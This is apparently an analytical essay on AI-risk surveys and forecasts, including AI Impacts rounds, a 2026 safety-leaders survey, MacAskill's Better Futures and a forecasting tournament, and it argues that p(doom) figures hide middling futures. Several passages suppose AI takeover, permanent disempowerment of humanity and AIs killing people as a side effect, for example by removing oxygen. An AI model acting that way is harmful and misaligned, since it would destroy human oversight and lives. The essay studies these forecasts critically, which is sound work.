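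He thinks people would survive a takeover mainly because the AI systems might care about humans a little. Another person, who replied with his own rough estimates, thought many humans would live fairly reasonable lives in about half of the takeovers he pictured.

Christiano breaks down the bad outcomes carefully but doesn't break down the other 54%. One reader of Young's post objected to assuming that all of that 54% is good. An immortal dictator might use AI to stay in power for a thousand years and then mellow or lose power. That wouldn't be a good future, but it isn't irreversible, so it would fall within the 54%.

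These numbers are very rough. Christiano said they should be treated as having "0.5 significant figures" and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. He also assumed that people will try to prevent a takeover. If nobody made any effort, he would put the chance of a takeover by human-built AI at around 50% instead of 15%.

### A survey of AI safety leaders

A more recent survey has the same gap. In February 2026, before an invitation-only meeting called the Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" They published results from the 59 people who agreed to share their answers.

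The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and overall they ranged from 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more, which helps explain why the mean is so far above the median.

The median respondent therefore gave 75% to everything else, and the survey had no question about how much of that would be good. It also didn't separate extinction from disempowerment, though some respondents did in their comments. One put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, on reflection, still had a major influence on it, even if humans as we know them were gone. A third wondered how much control most of us have over our lives today. These people could expect the same future and still give quite different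 answers.

The sample is also far from a cross-section of AI experts. People are rarely invited to a summit on existential security unless they already think existential risks deserve much attention, as the organisers themselves say. One critic estimated that the invited circle represents perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He also complained that the organisers had given attendees essays promoting some of the priorities that the survey then found popular. An organiser replied that many had probably answered the survey before reading them. The essays are more of a problem for the questions about priorities than for the 25% figure, but selection affects both. Although the survey is decent evidence of what this community thinks, it is poor evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

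The answers about priorities do suggest that many respondents worry about futures in which people survive. Of the 59, 43 wanted more resources for preventing humans from using AI to seize power, such as to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents also wanted more work on improving the futures in which humanity survives, and slightly less on takeover by misaligned AI. These answers don't show which outcomes they think are likely, because the question was about where *extra* resources should go. One respondent, for example, answered mainly according to which issues seemed most neglected.

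### Surviving without flourishing

In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher William MacAskill tries to estimate how good the future would be if we avoid doom. He divides the problem in two. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, whether through extinction or permanent disempowerment. "Flourishing" is the average value of the future if we survive, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future.

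MacAskill illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a flourishing score of 10%. He says his own views are close to this, with survival a bit more likely and flourishing a bit lower. In the example, eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise the chance of survival from 80% to 100%. Because a surviving future has only 10% of the best feasible value, the expected gain is 2% of that value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise the flourishing score from 10% to 100%. With an 80% chance of survival, the expected gain is 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the flourishing score from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

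A flourishing score is an average, so it doesn't directly give the probability of an intermediate world. A score of 10% could mean that every surviving future has 10% of the best feasible value, or that one in ten is perfect and the rest are nearly worthless. But the average does limit how common near-best futures, or eutopias, can be. These have at least 90% of the best feasible value, so if they made up more than about 11% of surviving futures, the average would exceed 10% even if all the others were worth nothing. With a 20% chance of catastrophe, near-best futures can therefore have a total probability of at most 0.80 × 0.11, or about 9%. That leaves between 71% and 80% for intermediate worlds.

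This range is much narrower than the 0% to 80% that a p(doom) of 20% gives by itself. But it depends on the flourishing score, and most people would not accept such a low score without a good argument.

MacAskill and Moorhouse first argue that near-best futures are a narrow target, because value behaves like a product of many factors. In their toy model, a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each scored at random between 0 and 1. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, while one at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034. By my calculation, only about 1.5% of futures in this model reach even half the 99.9th-percentile score.

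The second step is that people probably won't steer towards the target. Society could still hit it if most people came to agree on what is good and acted on it, or if a minority did so and bargained with everyone else. MacAskill thinks neither is likely by default.

You can resist the first step by holding what the essays call an "easygoing" view of value, on which many different futures come close to the best. For example, you might think that what matters is that people live the lives they want, and that abundance plus freedom is basically enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that most plausible moral views are "fussy". If value grows in proportion to resources, say, then even a future with half the best feasible value must use almost all the resources within reach, in some very specific way. I think this reply works well against people who already accept that sort of ethics, but others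 could reasonably take it as a reason to reject the ethics. The toy model also depends on the assumption that the factors are independent. A wise and well-run society might get most of them right together, which would make very good futures more common.

A reader raised another objection in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. The reader thought that future people will be so different from us that we should expect the future to be neutral on average, and asked about futures worse than nothing. Moorhouse answered that he and MacAskill had left negative futures out to keep the argument focused, and didn't consider them very unlikely. The range of 71% to 80% likewise assumes that no surviving future is worse than extinction. If a fifth of surviving futures were instead half as bad as the best are good, the average could stay at 10% with as many as 22% of surviving futures near-best,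 and the bottom of the range would fall to about 62%.

Another reader agreed that near-best futures are a narrow target but questioned the point of aiming at it. The essays compare reaching such a future to sailing to a remote island. This reader preferred to improve the ship, so that society drifts towards better waters, and accepted that it would probably settle somewhere good without ever finding the island. In effect, the reader forecast a pleasant intermediate world and was fairly content with it. Moorhouse hoped that both approaches would lead to similar actions, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power. He also warned against calling a future barren because it has only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value, since it might still be wildly better than the world today.

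### What an average risk conceals

A p(doom) is also an average, because people who are unsure how dangerous AI is have to average over the possibilities. For example, a forecaster might consider ten equally likely worlds. In nine of them, AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and in the tenth, where alignment is extremely hard, the chance is 91%. The average is 10%, but none of the ten worlds has a risk close to that.

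Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest, argues that real estimates of AI risk look like this. Bates asked 42 people with an interest in AI risk about six steps, all of which must happen for an out-of-control AGI to cause an existential catastrophe. The steps come from a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Assuming that someone builds AGI, the average answers were:

1. There are strong incentives to build AGI systems and use them: 97.2%.
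2. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive: 72.8%.
3. Nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity: 62.5%.
4. AGI encounters situations that give it the power to do a lot of damage: 85.1%.
5. It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity permanently: 57.0%.
6. This is an existential catastrophe: 87.2%.

Each answer assumes that the steps before it have happened. Multiplying all six gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. The same numbers also show where the chain breaks in the other 81.3%, which Bates lumps together as "No AI catastrophe":

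| How the chain ends | Probability |
|---|---|
| Little incentive to build and use AGI | 2.8% |
| Alignment is not much harder | 26.4% |
| Someone deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 26.5% |
| AGI never gets the power to do a lot of damage | 6.6% |
| AGI gets that power but doesn't permanently disempower humanity | 16.2% |
| AGI disempowers humanity, but this isn't an existential catastrophe | 2.7% |
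| Existential catastrophe | 18.7% |

The 16.2% scenario sounds a lot like muddling through, in which AI gets the chance to do serious harm but people somehow keep or regain control. The 26.5% scenario is more alarming, and it falls outside this definition of doom only because the AI would be doing what somebody told it to. "No AI catastrophe" therefore includes worlds in which someone uses AI to try to wipe out humanity.

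The 18.7% is calculated as if the average answers were certain. To find out how much the risk might vary, Bates picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in about half of these simulated worlds and 50% or more in about 5% of them. The results are mostly low because one low answer makes the whole product small. If one step has a probability of 2%, the total can't be higher than 2%, even if the other five are certain.

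Bates's headline risk of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the simulated risks (the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers). Very small numbers lower a geometric mean a lot. The risks in the ten imaginary worlds above also have a geometric mean of about 1.6%, though their ordinary average is 10%. Someone who doesn't know which of those worlds they live in should put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, because that is how often a catastrophe would happen across all ten. Likewise, when the answers are drawn independently, the ordinary average of the simulated risks should be about 18.7%, as before. Bates admits that one could dispute whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds, and puts more weight on the finding that most of the simulated worlds are fairly safe.

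Bates argues that if the risk is probably either very low or very high, it makes sense to prepare a strategy for each case and to work hard to find out which one we are in. But that finding doesn't make intermediate worlds more likely. A world with a low risk of catastrophe could be a utopia, a disappointment or a dictatorship.

The finding also depends on strong assumptions. The simulation uses disagreement among 42 respondents to measure how uncertain we should be. It requires every step to happen, so it leaves out other routes to catastrophe. It considers only one AGI, although containing the first dangerous system doesn't guarantee that people will contain the next. It also treats the answers to different steps as unrelated. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard may well think containment is hard too, but the simulation can combine one respondent's pessimism about alignment with another's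 optimism about containment, producing a world that neither believes in. Bates says the method is "incredibly brittle" to correlations like this. The share of worlds with a risk below 3% also fell from about half to between 35% and 40% when Bates used only the 14 respondents who considered themselves experts, or replaced the survey with adjusted estimates from Carlsmith and his reviewers.

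## What AI researchers say when offered five outcomes

A p(doom) covers one outcome and leaves the rest of the 100% undivided. Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has been asking AI researchers to divide all of it. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI goes to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. Respondents first assume that HLMI (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They then divide 100% among five descriptions of its overall effect on humanity in the long run:

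- extremely good;
- on balance good;
- more or less neutral;
- on balance bad;
- extremely bad, for example human extinction.

If the two extremes stand for utopia and catastrophe, the three answers between them give a rough probability for intermediate worlds.

Before AI Impacts, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) put a very similar question to respondents, and the screen showed them whether their answers added up to 100%. But HLMI in that survey only had to do most human professions as well as a typical person, so the two surveys cover the effects of rather different machines.

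### Four rounds

| Round | Whom AI Impacts invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | About 17% |
| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and one journal | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 1,580 | 10% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 results as median probabilities: 20% for extremely good, 25% for on balance good, 20% for more or less neutral, 10% for on balance bad and 5% for extremely bad. The medians for the three middle outcomes add up to 55%, compared with 25% for the two extremes.

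The median probabilities that researchers gave the five outcomes in 2016 add up to only 80%, so the 55% total for the intermediate outcomes can't be read as the chance they gave to an intermediate world.

### Why medians need not total 100%

To find a median, you put all the answers for one outcome in order and take the one in the middle. A different person can supply it for each outcome, so the five medians need not be a forecast that anyone made. Suppose there are only three respondents:

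| | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Total | Middle three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Ben | 10% | 40% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 100% | 85% |
| Cal | 10% | 15% | 10% | 25% | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Medians | 10% | 20% | 10% | 15% | 5% | 60% | 45% |
| Means | 30% | 25% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 100% | 55% |

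The medians total 60% because they ignore how high Ana's 70% and Cal's 40% are. (With other answers, medians can total more than 100%.) The means always total 100%, provided that each person's answers do. If p(i, j) is the probability that person i gives to outcome j, and there are n people, the five means add up to:

Σⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ p(i, j) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ p(i, j) = (1/n) × n × 100% = 100%

Changing the order of addition turns a sum of five averages into an average of n totals, each of which is 100%.

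Scaling the medians up to total 100% can overstate the middle. For 2016, it gives the middle 55 out of 80, or 69%. In the example, it gives the middle 45 out of 60, or 75%, when the actual average is 55%. The error arises because most people give the extremes a little probability and a few people give them a lot. Most of the missing probability therefore belongs to the extremes, but scaling spreads it over all five outcomes.

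The real answers for "extremely bad" are lopsided in this way. The median was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean was 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. The 69% figure for 2016 is therefore probably too high.

A better method would be to add each respondent's three middle answers first and then take the median of those sums. In the example, that gives 50%, which matches the total for an actual respondent, Cal.

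For 2022 and 2023, the means put limits on the middle. An average of 14% for extremely bad leaves 86% for the other four outcomes, and an average of 9% leaves 91%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, don't state the average for extremely good when they discuss the 2023 results. If U stands for that average, then:

M(2022) = 86% − U(2022)

M(2023) = 91% − U(2023)

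If the mean probability given to "extremely good" was 20% in 2023, the same as the 2016 median, then the three middle answers together got 71%. If it was 30%, they got 61%. For "extremely good" to match the three middle answers combined, its mean would have to be 45.5%, more than twice the 2016 median. A mean can be that far above a median, but many respondents would have to be very confident of an extremely good outcome. In 2022, "extremely good" would have matched the middle answers at 43%.

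Grace and colleagues found that the average probability given to the two extreme outcomes fell slightly from 2022 to 2023. Because the means total 100%, the combined average for the middle three must have risen by the same amount, though the medians barely changed.

### Hope and fear in the same forecast

In the 2023 round, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48.4% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, while 58.6% of the pessimists gave at least 5% to extremely good ones. Of all respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremes, and AI Impacts concluded that few are confident optimists or pessimists about advanced AI.

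The 68% is the share of respondents who are optimists, meaning they gave the two good outcomes more combined probability than the two bad ones. That share is compatible with almost any probability for the middle. Someone who gives 55% to "on balance good" and 45% to "on balance bad" is an optimist, and so is someone who gives the same percentages to "extremely good" and "extremely bad", though the first puts all their probability in the middle and the second puts none there.

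Polls that allow only one answer lose even more of this information. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on a Romanian technology site, reports a 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers. Of these, 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be very or fairly good, 19.4% somewhat bad, and 9.7% extremely bad. Someone who considered an extremely bad effect 40% likely might well have chosen "fairly good", so the 9.7% can't be compared with the 9% average in the AI Impacts survey.

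### Explosive progress with a middling result

Many AI researchers apparently don't share Zvi's expectation that the very largest technological changes will end either very well or very badly. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts also asked some respondents how likely global technological progress was to speed up dramatically after HLMI. The median answer each time was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty years.

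Suppose someone assigns an 80% chance to explosive progress and a combined 25% to the two extreme outcomes, as in the 2016 medians. Even if every extreme outcome came with explosive progress, that would account for only 25 of the 80 points. The other 55 would have to go to explosive progress that leads to an outcome between the extremes.

This person is hypothetical, because the medians come from separate questions. The averages for the extremes are also probably higher than the medians. With 40% on the extremes, the minimum would be 40 points instead of 55. Many respondents seem able to imagine an enormous change with a mixed result, though they may not have thought hard about it.

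### What the labels leave open

The five answers have no numerical definitions, so one researcher might call a future extremely good if AI cured most diseases, while another might also require an end to poverty and war.

The size of the intermediate category depends most on its upper boundary. Most respondents would presumably call a "common-sense utopia" extremely good, but by Moorhouse and MacAskill's standard it could count as intermediate. If everything researchers called extremely good were counted as intermediate, that category's share in 2023 would rise to 91%.

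At the other end, AI Impacts says in its methods *FAQ* that it isn't entirely clear what respondents mean by "extremely bad". Some wrote in risks other than extinction, and AI Impacts has the impression that AI researchers often worry about other things more than extinction. A forecaster who counts only extinction as catastrophe should therefore move some of the 9% into the middle as well.

The middle answers are no clearer. "More or less neutral" could describe a world in which HLMI changes very little, or one in which it brings huge benefits and equally huge harms. "On balance good" could describe a world with a lot of misery, as long as the benefits outweigh it.

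The survey gives some idea of what that misery might be. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about eleven worrying scenarios for the next thirty years. The shares of respondents who thought each one deserved substantial or extreme concern were highest for these five:

- false information, such as deepfakes: 86%;
- large-scale manipulation of public opinion: 79%;
- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses: 73%;
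- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations: 73%;
- worse economic inequality: 71%.

An engineered virus could cause a catastrophe, but the other four would most naturally lead to a damaged world where many people are still alive. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario can be concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, so these levels of concern are not probabilities.

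### Assuming the machines arrive

Because respondents assume that HLMI will exist, the question leaves out worlds in which AI never reaches that level. Most of those worlds are intermediate, including Aaronson and Barak's AI-Fizzle, so a forecaster has to include them when estimating the overall probability of an intermediate outcome.

Suppose someone thinks HLMI has an 80% chance of ever arriving, and gives the middle outcomes a 60% chance if it does and a 95% chance if it doesn't. Their overall probability for the middle outcomes is 0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 95%, or 67%. The five-answer question alone would give 60%. The survey therefore understates the probability of the middle outcomes for anyone who thinks they are more likely without HLMI than with it.

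Assuming HLMI is also odd, because AI Impacts tells respondents to consider whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone adopts them. A world that could build HLMI but bans it would still meet the definition, and life there might be very ordinary.

Respondents don't seem to understand the concept clearly either. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. But a different group, asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, gave a 50% chance only by 2116. Doing every task should be roughly the same as doing every occupation, and Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap of nearly 70 years. If a change of wording can shift the forecast by that much, respondents may be picturing quite different machines when they assume that HLMI has arrived.

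### Other ways to ask about extinction

Each respondent in the 2023 round also got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts assigned them at random. The results can be set beside the extremely bad answer:

| Outcome | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming HLMI | 9% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 16.2% | 5% |
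| Extinction or disempowerment because humans can't control advanced AI | 19.4% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances within 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |

Thirty-eight percent of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. On the other three questions, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, with the highest share on the question about control.

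Grace and colleagues consider the answers mostly consistent. They suggest that people who answered "extremely bad" mainly had extinction or permanent disempowerment in mind, since the medians are all 5% or 10%. The means are much harder to reconcile. Extinction is the survey's example of an extremely bad outcome, so it shouldn't be more likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. Yet the mean was 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment and 9% for extremely bad outcomes.

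The assumption of HLMI doesn't explain this. The overall risk from AI is a weighted average of the risk with HLMI and the risk without it. If the risk with HLMI is 9% and the average is 16.2%, the risk without it must be higher than 16.2%, so AI would have to be more dangerous if it never reached HLMI.

The question about control has a similar problem. Respondents gave extinction from losing control of AI a higher probability than extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is only one way the second could happen. Different people answered the two questions, but with 661 and 1,321 respondents, a gap of 3.2 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

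One possible explanation is that some respondents don't think permanent disempowerment is all that bad, a view that a few people took in the survey of AI safety leaders. Another is that people rate a disaster as more likely when they are asked about it alone than when it is one of five options. In that case, either the five-option question leads people to give the middle outcomes too much probability or the single question leads them to give too little, and the survey doesn't show which is closer to what they think.

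The difference is small compared with the total for the three middle answers. If the 9% were really 16.2%, and all of the increase came from those answers, their total would fall by about 7 points.

Headlines mostly left out these distinctions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes many from January 2024, all saying that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But 5% was a median, and none of the four questions was about extinction alone.

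Some critics think people who write 5% may mean a tiny probability. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the researchers showed them examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage.

AI Impacts replies that someone who thinks the probability is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that respondents who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines give similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. The first point is persuasive, but the second is weaker because people who already find AI alarming have more reason to think about it a lot.

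### The round published in 2026

AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, covers the extinction questions but doesn't give the results for the five outcomes.

According to Portfolio, respondents gave an average probability of 18.3% to extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances, up from 16.2% a year earlier. The median doubled from 5% to 10%. Across all three wordings of the question, the average was 18.2%, with 51% of respondents giving a probability of at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%.

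Opinion changed less than the doubled median suggests, and the average rose by only about two points. People like round numbers, so many answer exactly 5% or exactly 10%. The median therefore jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as more than half of respondents answer at least 10%, even if hardly anyone has changed their mind.

An average of 18.2% leaves 81.8% for utopia and the middle together but, like a p(doom), doesn't show how that remainder is split between them. Respondents expected HLMI sooner, with a 50% chance by 2042 instead of 2047, but their worries about the next thirty years had hardly changed. Most (83%) thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half thought the same about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

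Portfolio also mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write any answer. This is consistent with the 18.2% figure, because a person can think AI has an 18% chance of ending in disaster and still worry more about something that is already happening.

### Who answered

Most of the people AI Impacts invites to its surveys don't take part. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), one reader argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

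AI Impacts has replied to this at length. It writes to every author it can find instead of letting people share a link, and the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It also sends reminders and pays people about $50 to take part. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the last page, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them.

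A 15% response rate is also fairly normal for a survey this large. AI Impacts compares it with O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, whose survey was 53% larger but had a response rate of 4%. (It is probably the survey of 4,000 that Portfolio mentions.)

Among respondents who had given smarter-than-human machines little or very little thought, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. This is AI Impacts' best evidence against selection bias, because these respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey out of fear of AI.

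This makes it very unlikely that a few worried enthusiasts produced the 5% median. It is much weaker evidence that the averages are unbiased, because the median can stay the same while opinions change a lot. Between 2022 and 2023, the average probability given to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people giving them at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, but the median was 5% both times. An unchanged median therefore can't rule out a bias of similar size in the averages, which are needed to work out how much probability the middle gets.

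AI Impacts also found that women were only about two thirds as likely as the average researcher to respond, and that they generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. If more women had responded, the less extreme outcomes would probably have received slightly higher probabilities. The change would be small because women made up only about one in ten of the researchers invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

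AI Impacts invites researchers who publish at these venues, and the leading AI companies have been publishing there less and less. According to Portfolio, the authors think researchers at those companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 round.

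## What the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament measured

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Only about 30 of the experts answered as specialists in AI. Unlike AI Impacts surveys, which don't require respondents to defend their answers, the tournament had participants argue about their forecasts for months and offered them money for being accurate and persuasive.

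### Four stages and two kinds of payment

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed their forecasts with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Everyone could then revise.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated and revised again.
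4. Each merged team saw the other teams' forecasts and arguments, and its members could revise one last time.

The tournament had 59 questions, many of which covered several dates, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on them. Clancy, who needed forecasts of engineered pandemics, considers the results the best anyone can feasibly get, though not necessarily correct.

The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They couldn't do that for 2100, because most participants won't be alive then. Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argues that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly for that reason, and recommends also measuring how well forecasters predict one another's judgments. So for the later dates the tournament used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own probability, then predicted what the other superforecasters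 and experts would say, and earned more the closer those predictions were. Those who predicted others' answers well and also wrote persuasive arguments earned bonuses.

For example, a participant might believe AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction but expect the typical superforecaster to say 0.5%. Reciprocal scoring lets her report both numbers honestly, because only the 0.5% affects her pay. But it also means nobody earned anything for getting their own forecast for 2100 right.

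### Catastrophe and extinction

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: AI causes the death of more than 10% of humans within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction: AI kills everyone or reduces the population below 5,000 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Difference | 1.75 points | 9 points |

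The difference is roughly the probability of an AI disaster that kills more than 10% of humanity but doesn't wipe it out. If only extinction counts as a catastrophe, these percentage points belong to the futures between utopia and catastrophe.

Subtraction makes sense here because extinction by 2100 would also have to be a catastrophe. If a population of eight billion fell by no more than 10% every five years, about 1.5 billion people would still be alive in 2100. But subtracting one median from another gives only an approximation, for the same reason that the AI Impacts medians didn't total 100%. For example, if three forecasters put catastrophe at 2%, 5% and 20%, and extinction at 0%, 4% and 1%, the medians are 5% and 1%, which differ by 4 points. The forecasters' own gaps are 2, 1 and 19 points, so the median gap is 2 points.

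Taken at face value, the medians imply that superforecasters expected about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, and AI experts expected 25%. The share was even lower for nuclear war. Superforecasters put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, almost twice that of an AI catastrophe, but the probability of nuclear extinction at only 0.074%.

The teams' written arguments help explain why forecasters gave extinction such low probabilities. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples number around ten thousand, twice the threshold for extinction. Another compared remote villagers to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to hunt down because they pose no threat to it. Participants who expected more danger replied that an AI might kill everyone without hunting them, by removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal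 corroding or by cooling the planet to suit its computers. They also argued that several AIs might fight over resources and kill everyone as a side effect.

### The other 98%

Subtracting each group's probability of AI catastrophe from 100% leaves about 98% for superforecasters and 88% for AI experts. As with a p(doom), the remainder could include good, middling, and bad but not deadly worlds, and the tournament did not collect forecasts of how likely each is.

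Takeovers that leave people alive belong there too. One team argued that any AIs that interfered in human affairs would probably want "to control and not destroy", because people could be useful to them. The team gave this as a reason to expect fewer catastrophes.

The 98% also includes catastrophes not caused by AI. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 9%, so about 7 of the 98 points probably represent nuclear wars, pandemics and other disasters.

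The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten tried to work out what participants expected instead of catastrophe, but had to use forecasts from another source. He guessed that a society that is bad to live in is much more likely than a giant catastrophe, and warned readers not to take the guess too seriously.

Two of the tournament's other questions give firmer clues. One was whether Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. The other was whether the world economy will ever grow by more than 15% in a year. In a separate account of the tournament's AI timelines, Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave AGI a 74.8% chance by 2100 but such growth only 2.75%. A person who held both views, along with the 2.13% for AI catastrophe, would have to give a lot of probability to worlds that have AGI but neither explosive growth nor an AI catastrophe:

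P(AGI, no explosive growth, no AI catastrophe) ≥ 74.8% − 2.75% − 2.13% ≈ 70%

This is a minimum because it assumes that every case of explosive growth and every AI catastrophe happens in a world with AGI, and that the two never happen together.

The same calculation for AI experts gives 87% − 25% − 12%, or 50%. That figure is much less reliable, since only five AI experts answered the questions about AGI and growth. When 23 of the AI experts answered the growth question in a follow-up survey, their median was 5%, which would raise the minimum to 70%.

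Many of these worlds would presumably be intermediate, but growth is a poor test of utopia. An economy that grows by 5% a year from 2025 to 2100 stays well below the 15% threshold, yet ends up almost forty times as big. If people shared that wealth well, many might call the result a utopia.

The forecasters also may not have had very powerful AI in mind. In the follow-up survey, AGI meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or a transformation just as profound. The median superforecaster gave that a 13% chance by 2070, while the tournament median for Bostrom affirming that AGI exists was about 21% by 2050. The lower probability for the later date suggests that they expected Bostrom to apply a much weaker standard. So the 70% may include many worlds in which AI is impressive but people still do much of the work.

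### Assuming that AGI arrives

The follow-up survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023, also asked about extinction on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. Participants weren't paid for accuracy this time and didn't work in teams. Hadshar compares their answers with the forecasts that the same people had made in the tournament:

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
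| AI causes extinction by 2100 (tournament) | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Assuming AGI more than quadruples the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk by 2100 and triples the experts'. Even then, the median superforecaster gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving the century, so doubts about whether AGI will arrive can't explain most of the superforecasters' optimism.

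The increase may be smaller than it looks. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about the probability of "human extinction", without specifying a cause. Respondents who took it literally would have included nuclear war and pandemics. In the tournament, the median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was already 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts across all fields, the same figures as in the follow-up. Some respondents may have answered a broader question and hardly raised their estimate of the danger from AI.

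The survey also shows how inconsistent estimates of small probabilities can be. It defined "transformative AI" as any scenario in which the world economy grows by more than 15% in a year. The median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.8% chance by 2070, but gave growth above 15% only a 3% chance by 2100, even though anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The gap was larger among AI experts, whose medians were 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. If everyone had been consistent, the median for 2100 would have been at least as high as the one for 2070, so at least some people must have contradicted themselves. Perhaps the words "transformative AI" made fast growth easier to imagine.

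### Why debate changed so few minds

After four months of discussion, and despite rewards for persuasion, superforecasters and experts still disagreed about AI more than about any other risk. They disagreed about events that have never happened, but did much better when they had a record to consult. Astral Codex Ten points out that both groups made similar and reasonable forecasts of global warming and of how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency.

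Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the lack of movement puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence. They find it less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result will soon show that they were wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

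This explanation fits the worried side better than the sceptical one. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more concerned about AI than most, gave a more practical explanation, quoted in Astral Codex Ten. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 questions and encouraged them to look at more, which left little time for the central disagreements about AI. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He had most success with a man who couldn't see how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation. This resolved that doubt, but the man probably had others that they never discussed.

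Other participants described similar problems in the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Replies often took more than a week, and by then one person had forgotten the details of their own forecast. The teams had about a dozen members, mostly with anonymous usernames, who argued in comment threads instead of talking.

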